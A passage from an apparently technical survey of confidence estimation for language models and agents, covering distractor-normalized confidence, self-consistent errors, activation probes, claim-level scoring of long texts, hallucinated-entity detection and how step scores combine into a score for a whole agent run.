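adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

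Here cᵢ is the confidence in distractor i. A language-inference model sets the weight wᵢ, which is near 1 if the distractor contradicts the original claim and does not repeat another distractor, and near 0 otherwise. If the confidences are 0.6 for 1980, 0.6 for 1990 and 0.3 for 1985, the total is 1.5 and the adjusted confidence in 1980 is 0.4. "Born around 1980" would add almost nothing to the total, since it does not contradict the original. Taking the maximum with 1 prevents the method from raising the original confidence when every alternative has low confidence.

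On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence across ten candidate answers tended to be higher when its own answer was wrong, as the suggestibility account predicts. The answer it was most likely to generate and the answer it rated highest were the same for only 592 questions. Because the two often differ, the full method, DINCO, averages the adjusted confidence with self-consistency.

DINCO, with five distractors, five samples and P(True) for the ratings, had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879 on the trivia questions. Plain P(True) scored 0.240 and 0.817, and self-consistency with ten samples scored 0.236 and 0.785. Raising self-consistency to 100 samples barely helped and took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO. The 90 extra answers reduce sampling error but don't show how the model rates the alternatives.

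DINCO needs several generations and ratings, so it is not a single-pass method. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, sequence probability from one generation gave the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.800 with GPT-4.1 and 0.773 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. DINCO scored 0.786 and 0.762, and ten-sample self-consistency 0.750 and 0.748. But sequence probability was less well calibrated than DINCO with GPT-4.1, with an ECE of 0.263 compared with 0.089. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin withheld token probabilities, DINCO's AUROC with GPT-4.1 fell to 0.605.

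The method also misses some confident errors. If a model gives 95% to a wrong birth year and rejects all the others, its confidences are coherent, so the adjustment leaves the 95% unchanged.

### Errors that repeat

Every score based on agreement between samples misses errors that the model makes consistently. As the number of samples grows, self-consistency converges on P(a | x), the model's probability of giving answer a to prompt x. If a model dates a treaty to 1848 in 95% of runs and the true year is 1851, more samples will only make the 95% estimate more precise.

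In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such a mistake a self-consistent error. They count an error as self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So as models improve, checking for agreement may catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

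How often a unanimous answer is wrong depends on the model and the questions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters calculate figures from company filings and compared each answer with eight new samples. On the FinQA benchmark, between 15% and 23% of the answers that all eight samples matched were wrong. These accounted for nearly two thirds of all errors by Qwen3-8B but only about an eighth of those by Llama-3.1-8B, whose samples rarely all matched. With more samples, some of these errors would not have been unanimous. For example, a wrong answer that a model gives 80% of the time will appear in all eight samples about 17% of the time.

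*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) drew ten new samples for each error that models had made with high confidence. In models with assistant training, all ten samples gave the same invented name for 68.4% of these errors. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, close to chance, in instruction-tuned models. Repeated sampling can still help with some assistant models, since agreement among ten samples from GPT-4.1 reached an AUROC of 0.750 on SimpleQA.

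*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a high rate of repeated errors. Students on a graduate course took 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. On GPQA, gpt-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. But Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with a recorded version and again found high agreement, with the majority answer correct 48% of the time.

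Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. According to Althoubi's account of the study, shuffling them cut majority accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29. Such agreement reflects a habit of picking certain letters and is weak evidence about the science. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, prompting for reasoning lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

A drawback of reasoning is that it also makes the remaining wrong answers to a question more likely to match. Althoubi measured this by comparing each model with reasoning on and off, so the weights were the same in both modes. If four of eight samples are wrong, with three giving 12 and one giving 15, three of the six possible pairs of wrong answers match, so the chance of a match is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average chance in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter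 model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a mathematics set and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Since reasoning changes which questions a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions that both modes had failed at least twice. The average rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions.

Matching errors need not make majority voting less useful overall. Turning reasoning on reduced the fraction of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 0.37 to 0.14, so matching errors could outvote the right answer on fewer questions. On the mathematics set, voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement in accuracy with or without reasoning. But an operator who uses agreement as a confidence score has to consider the remaining errors, and a reasoning model's wrong answers are more likely to match across samples.

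### Whether a single pass can catch them

A single-pass score could in principle detect an error that every sample repeats, because it does not have to depend on agreement between samples. Tan and colleagues tested this with four models on the science and trivia questions. They built one test set in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and another in which all the wrong answers varied from sample to sample. Each set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and question sets.

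| Score | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails here largely because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed. It therefore gives nearly all of these errors its lowest value, and hardly any correct answer can look more certain. The other rows are more informative, since this selection doesn't force those scores to fail. Token probability lost most of its usefulness, while probes got worse but still ranked answers well above chance.

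Wang found a similar advantage for probes among the unanimous answers on FinQA. Linear probes on activations averaged over the written answer reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best of the token-probability scores and P(True) reached 0.55 to 0.63. The gap was widest for sign errors and for answers where the model read the right numbers but applied the wrong operation. If reviewers could check 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, ranking by the probe would catch 45% of all its errors, compared with 37% for P(True) and 20% for random selection.

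Part of the probes' performance does not depend on anything the model learned. In a pilot test over all answers, a probe on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.625 using surface features of the text, so 0.5 is too low a baseline. Probes also lost 0.07 to 0.16 of AUROC when Wang moved them between FinQA and a second set of financial questions. A loss at the upper end of that range would cancel their advantage. To avoid such a loss, an operator would need marked answers from the agent's own task.

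Reasoning problems add another difficulty because a wrong solution can fail in different ways. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution, usually eight or sixteen times per point, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. A solution counted as recoverable at a given point if the success rate there or at some later point was above 10%. They also trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and was well calibrated overall, but it often gave wrong solutions at least a 0.5 probability of being correct. The table shows how often it did so for each kind of failure.

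| Kind of wrong solution | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Not recoverable even from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Recoverable until a particular step | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 49% | 47% |

The probe can be calibrated and still miss so many errors because most of the solutions Subhnil and colleagues used to check its calibration were correct. It did best on solutions that were recoverable throughout, where a fresh attempt also has a good chance of producing the right answer and exposing the mistake. It did much worse on problems the model could not solve from any starting point. More attempts are least likely to help on those problems, so the probe and repeated sampling may share a weakness.

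The overlap is uncertain because an unrecoverable problem does not always produce a self-consistent error. A model can fail the same problem eight times with eight different answers, in which case agreement would correctly be low. Subhnil and colleagues classified failures by whether the model could still succeed, not by whether it repeated the same wrong answer, so their figures do not give the rate at which probes miss self-consistent errors.

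The pattern of misses also depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe used the same activations but was trained on the success rates after restarts, and it reversed part of the ordering. For the 8-billion-parameter model, in 76% of pairs the original probe scored a solution that became unrecoverable partway higher than one that stayed recoverable. The second probe did so in 40%. The activations therefore contain some information about the kind of failure that training on right and wrong answers did not reveal. However, the second probe was less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its training differed in other ways too.

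An agent might also need to identify which step to go back to. No single probe located the step where a solution became unrecoverable better than a rule that used only the solution's length. The rule works because these steps tend to come late, typically about 70% to 75% of the way through. Restarting the model from different points is a more direct way to search for the step, but it requires repeated sampling.

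A second model may also provide evidence. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read the finished answer and trained a probe on that model's activations. Combining the two models' probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 on the question sets used for training. The extra model only has to process the existing text, so the agent does not have to repeat its task.

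Different models can still make the same mistakes. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that the two smaller GPT models and the Claude models he paired them with chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

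## Long outputs

Agents often have to write letters, reports or summaries. These are harder to score than a date or a multiple-choice answer because they are long, they make many claims, and their later sentences depend on earlier ones.

### What length does to a probability

Suppose every statement on a 500-token page is true and the model gave each token a probability of 0.99. The sequence probability is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, which is useless as an estimate of whether the page is accurate.

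The usual length correction, here the 500th root, brings the score back to 0.99 but hides individual low-probability tokens. If one token in a date had a probability of 0.05, the corrected score would fall only from 0.990 to 0.984. A page without such a token but with slightly less predictable wording, at 0.98 per token, would score lower.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared this length-corrected score with the share of true claims in model-written biographies. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator therefore can't assume the score works for a new model.

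Length can also distort the tests that compare confidence scores. Many studies mark answers right or wrong by measuring their word overlap with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that marking errors unrelated to the confidence scores don't favor any particular score, although they can push every AUROC toward 0.5. If the errors and a score both depend on length, the score can look predictive when it is not.

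Suppose the reference answer is "1848". ROUGE-L F1, a common overlap measure, scores the answer "1848" at 1 but "The treaty was signed in 1848" at only 0.29, because one of its six words matches. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the longer answer counts as wrong. It also tends to have a lower sequence probability because it has more tokens, so sequence probability appears to detect an error that does not exist.

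Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores with four models, four question-answering datasets and seven ways of marking answers. Under the word-overlap and embedding-based measures, answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty scores. When a language model did the marking, length ranked last. Language-model marking also agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers, but it can introduce bias if the same model supplies the confidence score. These experiments used questions with a single correct answer. Longer texts vary much more in length, so a test of a score for them should also report the AUROC of length alone.

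### One number for many claims

A page can contain both true and false claims, so it has no single right-or-wrong outcome for a probability to describe. The texts Bouchard and colleagues studied contained about 25 claims each. If each claim has a 0.9 chance of being true, the expected share of true claims is 0.9, but the chance that all 25 are true is about 0.07 if the claims are independent.

A page's confidence score could estimate either the share of its claims that are true or the probability that all of them are true. The share suits a background briefing that someone will edit, while the probability suits a letter with payment instructions, where every detail must be right. An operator has to choose between them before checking calibration, because a score calibrated for one will be badly wrong for the other. Neither shows which claims are doubtful, so most recent methods score each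 claim separately.

### Mistakes that later text builds on

Token probabilities depend on the earlier text, including any mistakes. Suppose a model is writing about an invented botanist, Ana Reis, who was born in 1928 and took over the Coimbra botanical garden in 1971. For her birth year, the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.4 and 1928 a probability of 0.35, and writes 1931. Later it writes that she was 40 when she took over the garden, and gives "40" a probability of 0.97 because that follows from the two years already in the text. The birth year and the age are both wrong, but only the birth year has a low token probability.

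The suggestibility that Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe may cause a similar weakness in stated confidence if the page is still in the prompt when the model rates its claims. They found that a model tended to give rival claims a higher total confidence when its own claim was false, both on trivia questions and when writing biographies. This evidence is indirect because it concerns claims presented for rating, not text the model is still writing.

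Sampling can expose both mistakes about Reis, but only if the new versions start from the original prompt. One of them may use 1928 and give her age as 43. A version that continues from the middle of the page keeps 1931 and will probably repeat the wrong age.

### Comparing claims across versions

To score claims by sampling, the software splits the text into claims, checks each one against new versions of the text, and combines the results if the operator wants a score for the whole page. A language model usually does the splitting. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misstated the original text and 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. The model had also missed three claims.

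Suppose the original biography reads: "Ana Reis was a botanist. She was born in Porto in 1931 and directed the Coimbra botanical garden." The model writes three more versions from the same prompt:

- **Version A:** "Ana Reis, a botanist who studied ferns, was born in Porto in 1931."
- **Version B:** "The botanist Ana Reis was born in Porto in 1928 and directed the Coimbra botanical garden."
- **Version C:** "Ana Reis was a botanist. Born in Lisbon in 1934, she taught for thirty years."

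Support for a claim is the share of new versions that entail it.

| Claim in the original | Version A | Version B | Version C | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | supports | supports | supports | 1.00 |
| She was born in Porto | supports | supports | contradicts | 0.67 |
| She was born in 1931 | supports | contradicts | contradicts | 0.33 |
| She directed the Coimbra garden | silent | supports | silent | 0.33 |

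In practice, a language-inference model gives each cell a probability of entailment, and support is the average across the row. The average support over the four claims, 0.58, estimates the share that are true.

The birth year and the garden claim have the same support, but two versions contradict the year, while two don't mention the garden. A score that counted only contradictions would give the garden claim 1.00. Bouchard and colleagues tried both rules, and counting support ranked claims better for all five models on both of their question sets. Details that the model rarely repeats are apparently more likely to be invented. However, counting support also makes true but minor details look doubtful.

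Comparing whole pages works less well. Two biographies rarely entail each other in full, so semantic entropy tends to put each version in its own group. On biographies, its correlation with the share of true claims was 0.31 to 0.47 across the five models, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for average claim support.

Bouchard and colleagues used 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote ten extra answers to each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. The table compares AUROC for claim support and stated confidence.

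| Model | Biographies, support | Biographies, stated confidence | Science and geography, support | Science and geography, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Support did better in every case, although its lead was smaller on science and geography. It was less well calibrated on GPT-4o's biographies, where its ECE was 0.15, compared with 0.09 for stated confidence. The study did not test token probabilities or probes on individual claims, so it shows an advantage over stated confidence but not over single-pass scores in general. The science and geography prompts covered only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, and models may behave differently on obscure ones.

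### The cost of extra versions, and the problem of matching them

To check 25 claims against ten extra versions of a text, the support method has to generate those versions, extract the claims in one call and run 250 entailment checks. Five extra versions are nearly as good. Going from one to three raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. With five extra versions, an agent still has to write a long report six times.

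Different versions of a long output often cover different facts, in a different order and in different words. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, give this as a reason why sampling is hard to apply to single claims. Checking a claim against a whole version removes the need to find the matching claim. Splitting every version into claims and comparing them all in pairs would take about 6,250 checks per prompt, which Bouchard and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to test.

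One tested method merges the claims from all versions into a graph and scores each claim by its position there. With ten versions, it needs about 31 extra generations, and its AUROC never exceeded that of simple support by as much as 0.01.

Another approach turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. It took about 175 generations for a typical text and usually did worse than stated confidence. One difficulty was that many claims don't make good questions. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so different answers can all be right. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but reveals the answer.

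### Combining the scores, or removing doubtful claims

The plain average of claim scores was the best page-level score overall. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation with the share of true claims by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, partly because the lowest score is suited to estimating the chance that the page contains any error. It may still be the better choice for the letter with payment instructions.

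The software can also delete claims that score below a threshold and have a language model rewrite the page from the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90. But out of every 100 claims, this would delete 27 true ones along with 23 false ones. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust the shorter text too much, because the deletions hide the model's uncertainty. An agent with a search tool could look up the doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

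### Scoring the claims in one version

Single-pass scoring follows the same steps but doesn't need extra versions. If it uses token probabilities, a low one doesn't always mean that the model doubts a fact. As Fadeeva and colleagues explain, the model may also be unsure which topic to mention next or which of several equivalent words to use. Their claim-conditioned probability tries to isolate doubt about the fact:

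1. For each word in the claim, take the likeliest words the model could have written at that point, with their probabilities.
2. Put each alternative in place of the original word, and have a language-inference model compare the two texts.
3. Keep alternatives that entail the original text, since they mean the same thing, and those that contradict it, since they state a rival fact. Discard the others, which belong to a different kind of claim.
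4. Divide the probability of the words that preserve the meaning, including the original word, by the probability of all the words kept.
5. Multiply the results for all the words in the claim, counting function words such as "the" as 1.

Suppose the model writes "She studied botany", and for the last word it gave "botany" a probability of 0.30, "plants" 0.15, "chemistry" 0.15 and "abroad" 0.30. "Plants" means roughly the same thing as "botany", and "chemistry" would make a competing claim. "Abroad" would have started a different claim, so the score leaves it out. The score is (0.30 + 0.15) / (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.75, while the token probability of "botany" is only 0.30.

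Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies written by seven models in four languages, and it identified false claims better than simpler token-probability scores. In one biography of Madonna, it flagged an incorrect number of Grammy awards, whereas plain token probability flagged a true claim. The method needs the probabilities of alternative tokens and many language-inference checks, but the agent writes the page only once. Every probability depends on the earlier text, so Reis's wrong age would still look nearly certain.

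Getting a model's stated confidence in a long output takes a short, fresh prompt for each claim, so that the rest of the page doesn't influence the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin extended their distractor method to biographies and raised the correlation between confidence and page accuracy by an average of 0.072 over the best baseline, though this requires more prompts and sampled texts.

### Flagging invented names as the text is written

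A probe can score each token while the model is still writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to recognize invented entities, their term for names, dates, citations and similar details. An entity occupies a definite group of tokens, whereas a claim can usually be extracted only after the sentence is complete.

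To create training data, they had models write detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the entities as supported or not. The linear probe gives each token the score

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the list of activations for token i at a late layer, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Taking the maximum matters because in "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong.

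The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains prompts for detailed factual answers, HealthBench contains medical prompts that were not in the training data, and TriviaQA contains short trivia questions. The adapted probe is trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the network's weights.

| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, from token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
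| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, from several samples | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On long text, a single pass with a probe clearly outperformed this form of sampling. The probes had the advantage of learning from about 25,000 labeled answers, while the other scores needed no training. The comparison also doesn't show that probes would beat the support method, because Obeso and colleagues scored entities, Bouchard and colleagues scored claims, and the two groups used different prompts.

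The advantage was smaller on some other tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, token entropy beat the linear probe on short trivia answers, 0.94 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, semantic entropy and the linear probe both scored about 0.85 for the same model. On long text, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long ones.

Even the adapted probe found only about 70% of invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. In a report with 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented, it would catch about 14, miss 6 and wrongly flag 8. These figures depend on imperfect labels. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and in a separate test the labeling system found about 81% of deliberately inserted errors. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe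 with a small neural network and reports better detection, but it also concentrates on entities.

A check for invented entities can miss errors in how a report relates real ones. For example, a report might name the wrong company as the buyer of another when both companies are real. Obeso and colleagues' probes can catch some of these errors because their labels sometimes covered whole phrases, but the method does not target them reliably.

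An agent can use a probe to stop before it sends a doubtful detail. In a test on SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know" when any token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. An agent might avoid much of this loss by looking up the flagged detail instead.

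### Judging a text from its opening

Zhu and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the first part of an answer, so that software can stop unreliable answers early. Their score, Logit Magnitude, uses the raw logits instead of the probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so tokens with logits of 2 and 1 have the same relative probabilities as tokens with logits of 12 and 11. Zhu and colleagues use the size of the logits because it may reflect how much evidence the model has for its choice.

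The method scores each new token using its largest positive logits and keeps the M highest scores so far. If these have not changed for W tokens, it stops the model and averages the M scores. With M = 3 and W = 10, for example, the three highest scores might occur at tokens 4, 9 and 15. If none of the next ten tokens scores higher than any of these, the model stops at token 25. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the final score from the prompt alone.

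The method was tested on two general question-answering datasets and one based on medical records, with models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 3 families. On complete answers, Logit Magnitude was the best score or close to it for most combinations of model and dataset. The opening of an answer was often enough for an effective estimate.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that stopping early adds little error if the rest of the text would hardly have changed the estimate. An answer to one question may well meet this condition, but a report can introduce a new fact in every paragraph. Even if ten tokens in the first sentence show nothing unusual, the second page can still contain an invented citation. For long text, a score from the opening is better used to decide whether the agent should gather more information before writing the rest.

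### What the text leaves out

All these methods score what the model wrote, so they can miss omissions. Suppose an agent's summary of a contract leaves out a cancellation fee. Every claim in the summary may still be true, appear in every new version and contain no invented details.

Sampling can help if another version mentions the fee, but the support method checks only claims from the original, so it would still miss the fee. The graph method collects claims from all the versions, so it could add the fee to a rewritten summary. If the model omits the fee every time, generating more versions won't help.

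The usual benchmarks don't measure omissions. Bouchard and colleagues grade a biography by the share of its claims that are true, so it isn't penalized for leaving out an important event. Deleting doubtful claims can raise that share while removing information the reader needs. An agent that summarizes contracts therefore also needs a check against the contract itself, such as a list of terms that every summary must cover.

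## From confidence in steps to confidence in a whole run

An agent's run usually either succeeds or fails, whereas a page of text can contain a few false claims and still be useful. An agent that handles a return might look up the customer, find the order, check the refund policy and issue the payment. Software can attach a confidence score to each step, for instance from the token probabilities of the tool call. But the operator needs to know how likely the customer is to get the right refund, which depends on the whole run.

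### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for runs, which papers call step-level and trajectory-level calibration. A step score is calibrated if, among steps with confidence p, a fraction p achieve their local goal, such as finding the right order. A run score estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed, and the software can update it after every step. It is calibrated if, at each point in a run, a fraction r of the runs with estimate r go on to succeed.

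The run score has to be calibrated at each point in the run separately, because errors at different points can cancel. Suppose a score gives 0.7 to 100 runs after their first step and to another 100 after their eighth. If 80 of the first group and 60 of the second succeed, the pooled success rate is 70%, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though it is too low after the first step and too high after the eighth.

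Multiplying the step scores, the obvious way to get a run score, can fail even when every step score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent. The outcome of both steps depends on the same toss of a fair coin, and the run succeeds only if both steps do.

| | Both steps succeed on heads | Step 1 succeeds on heads, step 2 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of each step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
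| Confidence in each step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Product of the confidences | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Success rate of the run | 1/2 | 0 |

A constant confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for every step in the table, but the product of the step confidences is too low in one case and too high in the other. No formula based only on the step scores could be right in both cases, because the scores are identical.

The missing information is how the outcomes of the steps depend on each other. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

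P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1. The plain product is right only when ρ = 0.

The gap can be much larger in a longer run. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the steps always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all rely on having identified the right customer, the probability is 0.95. If no run contains more than one failed step, it is 0.50.

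The probability that a whole run succeeds is exactly the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. If ten steps each have a 0.95 chance of success but always succeed or fail together, the factors are 0.95 followed by nine ones. A calibrated step score may differ from this conditional probability because its calibration also covers runs in which an earlier step has already failed.

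Early mistakes tend to spoil later steps, so Lin and colleagues expect the correlation between an agent's steps to be mostly positive, which makes the product of the true step success rates too low. Overconfident step scores raise the product. If a model reports 0.98 for steps that succeed 95% of the time, ten of its scores multiply to 0.82, while the true rates multiply to 0.60. On short chains of questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had the larger effect and the product was too high. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands, dependence between steps mattered more. After the first few steps, the product of the true step success rates was too low for both models they tested. An operator therefore can't assume in advance that the product will be too high or too low.

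### Steps that the agent repairs

This arithmetic assumes that a run succeeds exactly when every step does, but agents often repair their mistakes. If a search for a misspelled name returns nothing, the agent can correct the spelling and search again.

With retries, a run can succeed more often than any single attempt at a step, which is impossible if failures can't be repaired. Suppose ten independent steps each work 95% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and gets one more try. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9975, and the run succeeds about 97.5% of the time. But the agent may be unable to undo a refund paid to the wrong customer, so runs with the same step scores can have very different success rates depending on which steps are reversible.

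Lin and colleagues discuss an alternative label that counts a step as successful if the task can still be completed after it. The misspelled search would then count as a success. With this label, a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, by definition. The label also rules out the second coin example, because a run that can never succeed already fails at step 1, and a confidence of 1/2 in that step is no longer calibrated.

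Nobody can tell from a step alone whether the task can still be completed. Math-Shepherd, a method that Lin and colleagues describe, estimates something similar for mathematics by sampling continuations from each intermediate point of a solution and recording how often they succeed. To do the same for an agent, the operator would have to restore the environment to the same state before each continuation.

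Another approach is to model recovery directly. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le (2026) that sorts an agent's situation into a few states and estimates the chance of moving between them. Suppose an agent that is on track finishes the task at the next step with probability 0.2, stays on track with probability 0.7 and goes off track with probability 0.1. Once off track, it recovers with probability 0.5, stays off track with probability 0.3 and fails for good with probability 0.2. If s and u are the chances of eventual success from on track and off track, then

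s = 0.2 + 0.7s + 0.1u
u = 0.5s + 0.3u

The solution is s = 0.875 and u = 0.625. The method needs far less data than estimating the outcome of every possible history. But it gives the same number to every run in the same state, so the choice of states limits its accuracy.

### Reducing many scores to one

Several other rules turn step scores into a run score, and they treat a weak step very differently. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give a general formula that covers most of them. They describe a run as a sequence of actions A and observations O. An action may be a tool call or a message to the user, and an observation is whatever the tool or user returns. If U stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a run with T steps is a sum:

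U(run) = U(task and first request) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | run so far) + U(Oᵢ | run so far, Aᵢ)]

Most existing methods keep only the action terms. Adding negative log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the product is one special case. Other methods keep only the most uncertain step or take a weighted average. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the last step gives that step's score.

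The table applies these rules to two invented runs. Run A has one very doubtful step, while run B is moderately doubtful throughout.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| First | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Last | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Run A scores higher by the mean, run B scores much higher by the minimum, and the two are equal by the product. The right rule depends on what the agent does at the third step of run A. A score of 0.40 matters little if that step is a lookup the agent can repeat, but a great deal if it is a payment. The SAUP method is designed to account for this by weighting each step's uncertainty according to the agent's situation, with weights that can be learned from data.

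Oh and colleagues tested simple averages with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow a company's rules. Token probability, token entropy and stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69, and many were close to guessing. The figures for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom are particularly uncertain because it succeeded on 96.5% of those tasks, which left few failures to detect.

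An average ignores what an action is for. If an agent doesn't know which of two orders a customer means, it should ask. The customer's reply removes the doubt, but the early uncertainty stays in the average. On the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones. A low action probability can also be harmless. For example, checking the order before the account may be as good as the reverse, and the model then splits its probability between two correct actions.

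### A comparison on tool-use tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared single-run scores with repeated runs on the same tasks. They used five models: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were 200 multi-turn problems from BFCL-v4, a tool-calling benchmark, and the retail (114 tasks), airline (50) and telecom (114) parts of τ²-bench. Each benchmark marks a run as a success or a failure, mostly by checking the tool calls or the system's final state.

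Bouchard and Chauhan adapted three kinds of score to whole runs. For each task, the agent made one run at temperature 0, and they used every score to predict whether that run succeeded. The agent then made three more runs at temperature 0.7, which they used only for the agreement scores.

They computed three scores from the token probabilities of each action, leaving out the model's reasoning: sequence probability, its length-corrected version and an entropy-based score. They then combined each score across steps by taking the mean, minimum, first or last value, which gave twelve scores in the main comparison.

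For self-assessment, the model read the transcript up to its last action, along with the company's rules and the tool descriptions. It then gave either P(True) or a stated confidence that the task had succeeded. This takes one extra call.

The simplest measure of agreement checks whether the runs' final messages contradict each other. Four others compare the runs' actions by the first action taken, the set of actions used, how often each action occurs, or their order. The set measure divides the number of actions two runs share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the original run used a message, a customer lookup, an order lookup and a refund, and another run made an exchange instead of the refund. They share three of five actions, so their agreement is 0.6.

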